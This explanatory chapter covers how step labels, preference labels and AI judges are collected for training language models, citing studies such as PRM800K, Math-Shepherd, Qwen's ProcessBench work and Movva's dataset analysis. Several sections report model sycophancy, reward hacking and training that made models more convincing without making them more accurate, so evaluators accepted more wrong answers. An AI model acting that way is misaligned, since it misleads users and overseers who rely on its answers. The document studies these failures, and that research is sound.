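A preference records which of two responses is better, whereas a step-level label records whether one part of a response is correct. In arithmetic, the label can also be checked against the correct calculation. If an annotator preferred the theater solution to one that ended in 140, the preference would not record the mistake in step 2.

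Labs use step-level labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. The loss has the same form as the one for soft labels, with a label of 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, summed over the labeled steps. To score a whole solution, researchers multiply the step scores or take the lowest. Scores of 0.99, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 have a product of 0.08 and a minimum of 0.10, so one bad step gives the solution a low score under either method. Multiplying also penalizes length, since 20 steps at 0.99 each give 0.82.

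Labels after the first error are harder to define. If step 3 is wrong, step 4 may follow logically from it but still rest on a mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by recording only where the first error occurs. Marking only the first error is also quick for annotators. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a manual page for an annotation tool, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software marks all the earlier ones correct.

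### PRM800K

OpenAI released the best-known set of human step labels, PRM800K, in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels on model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. OpenAI trained the model to write each step on a new line, so software could split the solutions at line breaks. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that weren't wrong but made no progress.

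In one problem, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The annotator marked the first two steps neutral because they only restated the goal and proposed a method. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, so the annotator marked it negative. The annotator did not have to label the more than a dozen steps that followed. The work took under five minutes, including labels for four alternative versions of the third step.

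In the first phase of the project, annotators often labeled several alternative steps at each point, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. In the second phase, they stopped at the first error, which saved time on long solutions.

OpenAI also chose which solutions to label. In each round of the second phase, it used its best process reward model so far to find solutions that scored highly but ended in the wrong answer. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the reward model had failed to detect, so labeling it could help improve the model. However, a solution like the theater example would not meet these criteria, because its answer is right. The method therefore favors errors that a final-answer check can already detect.

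All annotators first labeled the same 30 screening questions, and OpenAI later mixed gold items into their work. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept annotators who agreed with more than 75% of the gold labels, and infers that up to 25% of the final labels could be wrong. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since 75% was the minimum for staying on the project, not the average.

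OpenAI tested its process reward model by using it to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The chosen solution had the right answer 78% of the time, significantly more often than solutions chosen by a reward model trained on final answers. This was a strong result in 2023, but it depended on generating so many solutions per problem.

### A smaller difference on easier problems

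Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had made a similar comparison about six months earlier with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem and a correct solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. They counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. After discarding about 20% of the data, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, roughly one-eightieth as many as PRM800K.

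They generated 96 solutions per problem and tried different ways of choosing one:

| How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step, among solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped about equally. The 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, or as high as 8.3% if one was enough, so its difference from 3.5% means little.

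One reason is that the reward model trained on final answers seemed to learn to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels only 77%. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, and spotting the bad step may be easier than working out the answer.

The type of training mattered more without a reward model. A model trained only to reach correct final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained an error 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

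OpenAI may have found a larger benefit because its problems were harder and took more steps, or because it had many more labels. The two studies differ in both ways, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered more.

### Estimating a step from what follows

For Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, the cost of human labels was a reason to automate the work. In their method, a model continues the solution from a given step N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one:

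soft estimate = number of continuations with the right answer / N

A hard estimate is simpler. It marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and incorrect if none does.

Suppose a model continues the theater solution eight times after "12 × 15 = 170". Five continuations answer 140, but three redo the multiplication and answer 150. The soft estimate is 3/8, and the hard estimate marks the false step as correct.

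More continuations make this problem worse for hard estimates. If each has a probability s of recovering from a wrong step, the chance of marking the step correct is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

With s = 0.2, this is 59% for four continuations and 83% for eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports the same pattern on 160 hand-labeled steps. Its hard estimates were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

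The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If the model can finish a correct solution only 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in 43% of cases, and the method will mark a correct step as wrong.

These errors arise because the method estimates the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct the estimates for cases where a model fixes its earlier mistakes. As models get better at this, the uncorrected estimates for wrong steps rise.

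Even so, a reward model trained on the automatic labels was better at choosing solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and its solutions were more like those in the test, so the result does not mean that each automatic label was more accurate than a human one.

### The Qwen comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on automatic estimates, on labels from a model judge, and on the human labels in PRM800K.

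In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the researchers counted how many of the picks had correct final answers. In the other test, ProcessBench, the model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions so that a model that approves every solution gets zero.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of eight: right answers | ProcessBench score |
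|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic estimates | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels did worst on the first test and best on the second, ProcessBench. The first test is weak evidence for preferring automatic estimates, because the three results are within one percentage point of each other and a simple majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2%. It also counts any right answer as a success, so detecting the errors in the theater solution would not raise a reward model's score. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, even though there were less than a third as many human-labeled samples.

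Zhang and colleagues then kept only the samples where the automatic estimate and the model judge put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the samples remained, and training on these worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points higher than the model trained on human labels.

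The filtered data also helped reward models find wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which is the problem step labels are meant to solve. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to very hard competition problems. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's estimates found the error in 1% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 28%, and the one trained on filtered data in 56%. The human labels worked better than either automatic source alone, but using two automatic sources to check each other worked better still.

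### What has replaced human step labels

Many developers have since avoided step labels by rewarding correct final answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, recommends checking results with a program wherever possible, because a program is fast, nearly free and always gives the same result the same score. A model in training can also find weaknesses in a learned reward model more easily than in a program.

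*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why DeepSeek dropped process reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1. In general reasoning, the developers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. They also concluded that training on step scores from a reward model would lead to reward hacking, and that they would have to keep retraining the reward model.

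Some newer methods still use process rewards as a supplement. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, which keeps a model from being rewarded for convincing reasoning that leads to a broken program.

Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the steps are the answer. If a proof is written in a language with exact rules, a formal proof checker can verify each line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) shows a short logic proof in which each line names the rule or assumption behind it. Nobody has to label the steps of such a proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

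Developers can check proofs written in ordinary language with a model critic, which looks for mistakes and explains them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score whole proofs as 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a critic to predict the scores. The critic could give a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that didn't exist, so mathematicians also scored its explanations, and the researchers trained a second critic to check the first.

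In the last two rounds of training, the critics replaced human labeling entirely. If enough of their analyses confirmed a flaw, the proof got the lowest score, and if none did, it got a 1. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. People had taught the critics what a good proof and a good criticism look like but had not labeled proofs step by step.

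Critics have also overtaken process reward models at finding errors in difficult proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps in leading models' solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, acting as a critic, averaged 87% between its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Qwen's largest process reward model scored 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models tended to approve nearly every step.

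Labeling took more than 500 hours including reviews, or about 16 minutes per step. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, each step would cost about $27 before the vendor's charge. A set the size of PRM800K would cost over $21 million, which helps explain why experts label such proofs for tests but rarely in bulk for training.

### Where people still label steps

People still label steps in computer-use tasks, where an agent operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. Each action is a natural step to label, and *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out that a single mistake, such as closing the wrong tab, can ruin the whole attempt. Checking only the finished file also gives a score of zero both to an agent that fails at the first of nine subgoals and to one that fails at the last.

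The largest recent example is *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark with 67,264 human labels on agents' attempts at 305 tasks. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether that subgoal was possible. If it was possible, they recorded whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

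At first, experienced reviewers commented on the annotators' work, but they found it hard to give thorough feedback on such long tasks. NVIDIA then had the reviewers label each task themselves before seeing the annotator's labels, and the software highlighted the differences. Agreement between the reviewers' and annotators' labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, far higher than in most preference data. The labeling questions are narrower than asking which response is better, and most have a factual answer.

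The project took more than 5,000 hours, which would cost $150,000 at $30 an hour. Judging the same attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort cost about $250. The model scored 94 for recognizing completed subgoals, compared with 98 for people. For judging whether a subgoal was possible, it scored 62, compared with 92 for people, and it labeled far too few subgoals impossible. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging whether a subgoal is possible is more subjective, since a missing menu option may be hidden in a submenu.

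In recent public work, people mostly label steps to test or audit models, while other models label the training data. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) evaluates its step judgments against human labels, then uses model-generated rewards to train an agent. For *ComputerSD* (2026), the model Kimi K3 labeled all 34,188 training steps. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information, also used a model's labels. The researchers checked only 50 attempts by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. Commercial labs may buy step labels for training without disclosing it, so these projects are only a partial guide to current practice.

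Models can also label the steps of specialist reasoning. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), models label the steps of data analyses, and experts check the models' explanations and a set of labels before the models label more analyses. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical reasoning using a model that grades each step against a rubric.

Medical professionals play a larger role in *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for which they review the reasoning steps and correct wrong error labels. Three models then vote on whether to adopt each correction. The vote guards against one reviewer's mistakes, but it could also reject a correction that only a doctor would know to make.

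## How collection choices show up in the model's behavior

Any of the choices described so far, such as who compares the responses or how a lab combines their votes, could change how the model behaves. The best test is to change only one choice, retrain the model and compare the results. The Community Alignment researchers did this with candidate responses, and found that models learned far more about broad values when the responses differed in those values. Few other public experiments go as far. Most studies look for patterns in existing datasets, which show what a model could learn from the labels but not what it did learn. Some popular explanations of how chatbots write have little evidence from either kind of study.

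### Retraining on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied the annotators, the rating scale and the aggregation rule in one project. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

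Ratings differed between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which means that if half of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046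 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

The choice of annotators therefore had a small effect on the models. GPT-4o-mini set the standard for emotional awareness, so those results don't mean that liberal or white annotators produce better models. The researchers checked its scores against two experts on only 50 responses. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users, but the experiment did not test this. The samples were also small. The 138 Black participants gave five ratings each, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

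The aggregation rule made a bigger difference:

| How the researchers used the toxicity ratings | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

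Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, but it also provided three times as many labels, so some of the difference may come from having more data. The difference in the amount of data is an even bigger problem when judging unanimous ratings, which covered only about 15% of the responses. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did, and these two are easier to compare because each produces one label per response.

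Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority vote suppresses minority views. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that three people choosing among five ratings often have no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, so ratings of 1, 2 and 5 could produce any of the three, while their average is 2.7, which rounds to 3. This would explain why majority vote did barely better than one person's rating. The experiment is a good argument against majority votes on five-point scales, but it may not apply to choices between two responses, where three annotators always produce a majority.

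Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on binary ones (0.242 against 0.198), with a three-point scale in between at 0.225. However, everyone had used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings afterward. People given only two options might have answered differently. The binary version also had less data because it left out neutral ratings. Two responses are more likely to get the same rating on a coarse scale, which leaves fewer pairs with a winner to train on.

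The preference pairs for toxicity reduced toxicity by 0.243 on their own, but by only 0.159 when the researchers combined them with the pairs for emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount either way. A lab that collects several kinds of judgment may therefore lose some of the benefit if it puts them all in one dataset.

All the prompts concerned gender and came from collections designed to reveal bias or provoke harm. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The seven models the researchers trained were also uncensored, so their toxicity had more room to fall than an ordinary chat assistant's. The 53% and 22% figures could be very different for everyday requests.

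### What annotators reward in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues looked for patterns in existing labels using software that finds differences between responses. A model turns both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then reduces the difference to 32 possible features, about four of which apply to a typical pair.

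Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what the responses differ in, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much the feature affects which response wins:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)))

Here the feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it, β is the feature's effect, and γ is the effect of length. Including length keeps β from reflecting a feature's tendency to make responses longer.

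The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because the method is unlikely to detect correctness. On the remaining data, the features provided about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. These are some of the associations they found, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
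| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
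| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Arena's voters and Anthropic's annotators seem to prefer opposite kinds of replies to harmful requests, which may be partly because they had different tasks. Anthropic's red-teaming annotators had to identify the more harmful reply, whereas Arena's voters choose the reply they like better, and people are unlikely to enjoy having their own request refused. A lab that mixes the two datasets trains its reward model on contradictory labels.

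When the researchers read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the request. The prompt that asked for "diverse values" may have introduced these themes. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, since about 75% of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, including when a user asks about it.

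These are correlations, so another difference between the responses could explain some of them. Movva and colleagues also tested refusals experimentally, by taking up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and retraining a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The retrained model still chose wrongly more than half the time.

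The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the change. But the 37 points measure a reward model's choices on a test, not how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Swapping labels also replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers'. That is easy to defend for a request to help with a crime, but harder to defend for sexual roleplay between adults, which Arena's voters also liked.

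The same votes affect how people compare finished models. When the researchers recalculated Arena's ranking with the swapped labels, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Length and formatting

A small share of the data can determine how a model formats its answers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 preference pairs, and in only 1,000 of them does one response use bold text while the other doesn't. If the bold response wins 900 of those, the Bradley-Terry formula gives bold text a score advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2. The other 99,000 pairs can't reduce that advantage, because their responses don't differ in bold text.

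*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of format bias by adding preference pairs that favored a particular format to the reward model's training data. Even when these pairs made up less than 1% of the data, the reward model learned a strong preference for that format, and language models trained with it used the format more. This is some of the clearest evidence that a slight bias among annotators can strongly affect a model's behavior.

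In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for longer answers alone, and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had given. Much of that apparent improvement in quality may therefore have reflected a preference for longer answers, at least on the older models and datasets they used.

Newer work shows that people differ more about formatting than the average suggests. In the Community Alignment data, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues mention for any dataset. They estimate that 18% of the annotators nevertheless preferred paragraphs, and annotators disagreed about this feature more than any other. A single reward model trained on these labels would favor lists even for that 18%. Learning each annotator's preference about lists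 from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices. Formatting is also fairly safe to personalize, because it does not involve telling people what they want to hear.

### Sycophancy

Annotators can prefer responses that match the user's views even when the user is factually wrong. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that supported the user's mistake to one that corrected it.

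In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", researchers optimized responses against the reward model used for Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased, but others did not. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so annotators' comparisons cannot be the whole cause. Pretraining text contains plenty of polite agreement, and the example answers used in fine-tuning may too.

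The more recent analysis by Movva and colleagues shows that people don't always prefer agreeable answers. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance and emphasized negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them, possibly because Reddit users vote on replies to someone else's question, whereas the annotators judged replies in their own conversations. This fits John Schulman's suspicion that letting prompt writers judge the replies encourages sycophancy. But Reddit's replies were also written by people, on a site with its own norms, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

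OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, but this case is weaker evidence about annotators because it involved feedback from users rather than from people hired to follow guidelines.

### Confident mistakes

An annotator who doesn't check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by having models answer the same requests more or less assertively. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, though they compared existing models that differed in other ways.

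Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback. Their evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a program written to solve a problem. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

This is strong evidence that training can make mistakes harder to notice, though the researchers did not test whether more time would have helped. Someone with an hour and permission to run the program would probably catch more errors, but a better model might produce errors that take longer than an hour to find.

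Anthropic's 2022 data shows similar patterns. Annotators disliked uncertainty, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's win rate by 7 points. Movva and colleagues note that earlier research found that models trained on this data became overconfident. The annotators may only have wanted an answer instead of an evasion, but a reward model can fit the same labels by penalizing any expression of doubt.

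Raters like confidence less on contested subjects. PRISM's participants, many of whom discussed topics such as abortion and religion, disliked responses that asserted definite opinions. They disliked refusals to take any position even more, and preferred neutral answers with some substance. A lab that collects only requests for practical advice would miss this pattern, and its model might learn to answer questions about abortion as definitely as it answers practical ones.

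### Whether annotators in Africa gave chatbots the word "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In a 2024 Guardian newsletter, the journalist Alex Hern suggested that the models picked up the vocabulary of annotators whom AI companies hire in Africa. He said "delve" is common in Nigerian business English.

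The story is true only if annotators in Africa supplied many of the comparisons, they prefer these words and do so more than other people, and training turns that preference into overuse. The evidence for even the first condition is thin. Among the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, the largest groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. OpenAI did use workers in Kenya, but the best-known reports describe them labeling toxic text rather than choosing between chatbot answers.

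Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 overused words and searched for them in collections of English from different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in Nigerian English or any other variety. Most of these collections have only about a million words, so they could miss a difference in rare words.

The researchers also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no clear preference overall (p = 0.174), but when the abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% of choices went to the version without the overused words. By 2024, some participants may have known "delve" as a sign of AI writing. The researchers had also made ChatGPT include randomly chosen words, which could have made those abstracts worse.

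Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared a small Llama model before and after post-training, and found that its use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words. They then had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of each abstract, and paired a version containing many overused words with one of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded almost half for inattention, haste or incomplete work.

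Participants chose the version with more AI-favored words 52.4% of the time. In a simple test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent, this is significantly above 50%, the value for no preference. But each person made up to 20 choices, and there were only 30 pairs. The researchers' other analysis accounts for this, but it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, which isn't useful. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

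Even a real preference this small could matter. If a model started out equally likely to write either version, the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 would make the favored one nearly seven times as common:

exp(ln(0.524 / 0.476) / 0.05) = 6.8

However, the experiment can't test the claim about Africa. It had no participants from Britain or the United States for comparison, and the researchers removed every abstract containing "delve" because the word had become notorious. Detecting a difference of 2.4 points between two countries would require about 6,800 choices from each, even if all the choices were independent.

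Two follow-ups from 2026 looked at more models but did not involve annotators. In Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, the researchers had base and post-trained versions of six models continue 42,000 abstracts, then compared the results with the human originals. If H, B and I are the shares of passages that contain a word in the human, base and post-trained text, its score is

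score = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human passages, 3% of the base model's and 7% of the post-trained model's. Its score is the 4-point increase after post-training minus the base model's existing 1-point overuse, or 3 points. In all six model families, the post-trained version used high-scoring words more than the base version. "Furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" were among the top 20, but "delve" was not, partly because the score favors words that are already common.

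Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, used the same six families and reported that their results matched earlier work. The two papers make a good case that much of the overuse arises after pretraining. But Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning on example answers from those of training on preferences. If the example answers often used "furthermore", the model could have learned it by imitation before anyone compared two responses.

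Other explanations don't depend on where annotators live. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar academic text may take elaborate words as a sign of quality. They also point out that annotators tend to be young and that nearly all the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up an existing change. A lab could separate these possibilities by having people of different ages in several countries judge the same pairs, with and without time to read them properly, then training a model on each group's choices and comparing how often the resulting models use these words.

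## What people still label as pipelines turn synthetic

A model can replace the human annotator in a comparison. It receives the prompt, two responses and the criteria, and returns a label, which the lab stores as a preference pair, as it would a human label. Researchers call these labels AI feedback and the model that produces them a judge.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the first large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training, according to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data. A model followed written principles to revise example answers and label comparisons. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says synthetic data later spread because it was cheap and fast to produce, and because models as good as GPT-4 became available. Earlier models, such as Llama 2, were too unreliable.

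*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used a typical set of instructions. They told each judge to compare two responses on six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the responses' order and length. The judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict. A lab can ask twice, swapping the order of the responses, and keep the pair only if the same response wins both times.

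### Cost, consistency and bias

A thousand judgments from the five 2026 language models in that study cost between $0.31 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and $7.28 (Claude Sonnet 5.5). On the earlier assumptions, a thousand human judgments would cost $7,500 at ten minutes each or $2,250 at three, including the vendor's charge. Human judgments therefore cost roughly 300 to 24,000 times as much. The researchers also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text and cost $0.02 to $0.20 per thousand judgments.

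When the researchers sent everyday prompts again, the five language models gave the same verdict on 91% to 98% of them. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two models that almost always repeated their verdicts and also strongly favored responses in one position.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels on the MT-Bench dataset. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding ties, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it because 85% agreement on two equally common options gives a kappa of 0.70. The kappa figures probably include the pairs that people called ties.

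Their results for an older and a newer model show where judges have improved:

| Judge | Kappa with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with labels for correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The newer model was far better at recognizing a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. People disagree about which answers they prefer, which limits how high the preference score can go, so the small gain doesn't prove that judges have stopped improving at matters of taste.

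Model judges come closer to human agreement levels when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI, had people and a model check whether responses broke a specific rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Judging suggestions for improving a user interface was harder. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of annotators and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, while experts reached 0.72 with each other. The models were compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's label, so the remaining gap is probably larger than it looks.

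Manning's summary gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. "Low bias" is generous, since people have shared biases too, but the distinction is useful because only noise cancels out over many labels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges matched human labels less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

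Some of the best-known biases of model judges have faded. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses changed 21% of verdicts from one 2024 model and 37% from the other, beyond the changes expected from asking again. For the 2026 models, the figure was at most 6%. The 2026 models also penalized padding, which the oldest model had rewarded. However, an emotional tone affected them as much as it had the older models. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry or cheerful could make it lose, although the rewriting may also have made it less clear.

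AI judges may also favor formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose the version with Markdown formatting 57% of the time, and four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human figure comes from only two people judging 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Since people and models make different mistakes, a lab may get better labels by using both. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues developed a way to decide which pairs should go to people:

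1. Collect human and AI labels for the same pairs. The researchers created MultiPref for this purpose.
2. Train reward models on many mixtures, using human labels for some pairs and AI labels for the rest, and test each reward model.
3. Train another model to predict a mixture's test score from the kinds of pairs that have human labels.
4. For a new dataset, choose the mixture with the best predicted score, send those pairs to people and have a model label the others.

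The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because a model can handle the simplest prompts, while annotators also struggle with the hardest ones.

A simpler method is to send people the pairs on which the judge is unsure. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional rewrites reversed even confident ones, so people would also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

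Suppose a lab has 50,000 pairs. Having people judge each pair once, at $7.50 per judgment, would cost $375,000. Having them judge only the least certain 20% would cost $75,000, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could label the other 40,000 for about $290. Human work would still make up nearly all of the cost, so the lab's main decision is how many pairs to send to people.

### Using a small human set to guide the rest

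Human labels can also guide a model as it labels other pairs. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, started with a pool of 40 million preference pairs. People carefully verified a small set, and language models labeled more pairs using similar verified examples as a guide. The developers trained a reward model on the results, checked it against the verified set, and collected more labels for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Reward models then filtered the rest of the pool without human help. The final training set had 26 million pairs, far more than people could have checked.

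*PrivacyAlign* gives some direct evidence that examples help. AI judges agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels when given human annotations of responses to the same prompt. But the comparison with the researchers' labels covered only 30 prompts, and in the condition with the most context, the judge was given annotators' labels for the response it was judging. These results show that a judge can use human annotations, but not that it can apply them to a new prompt.

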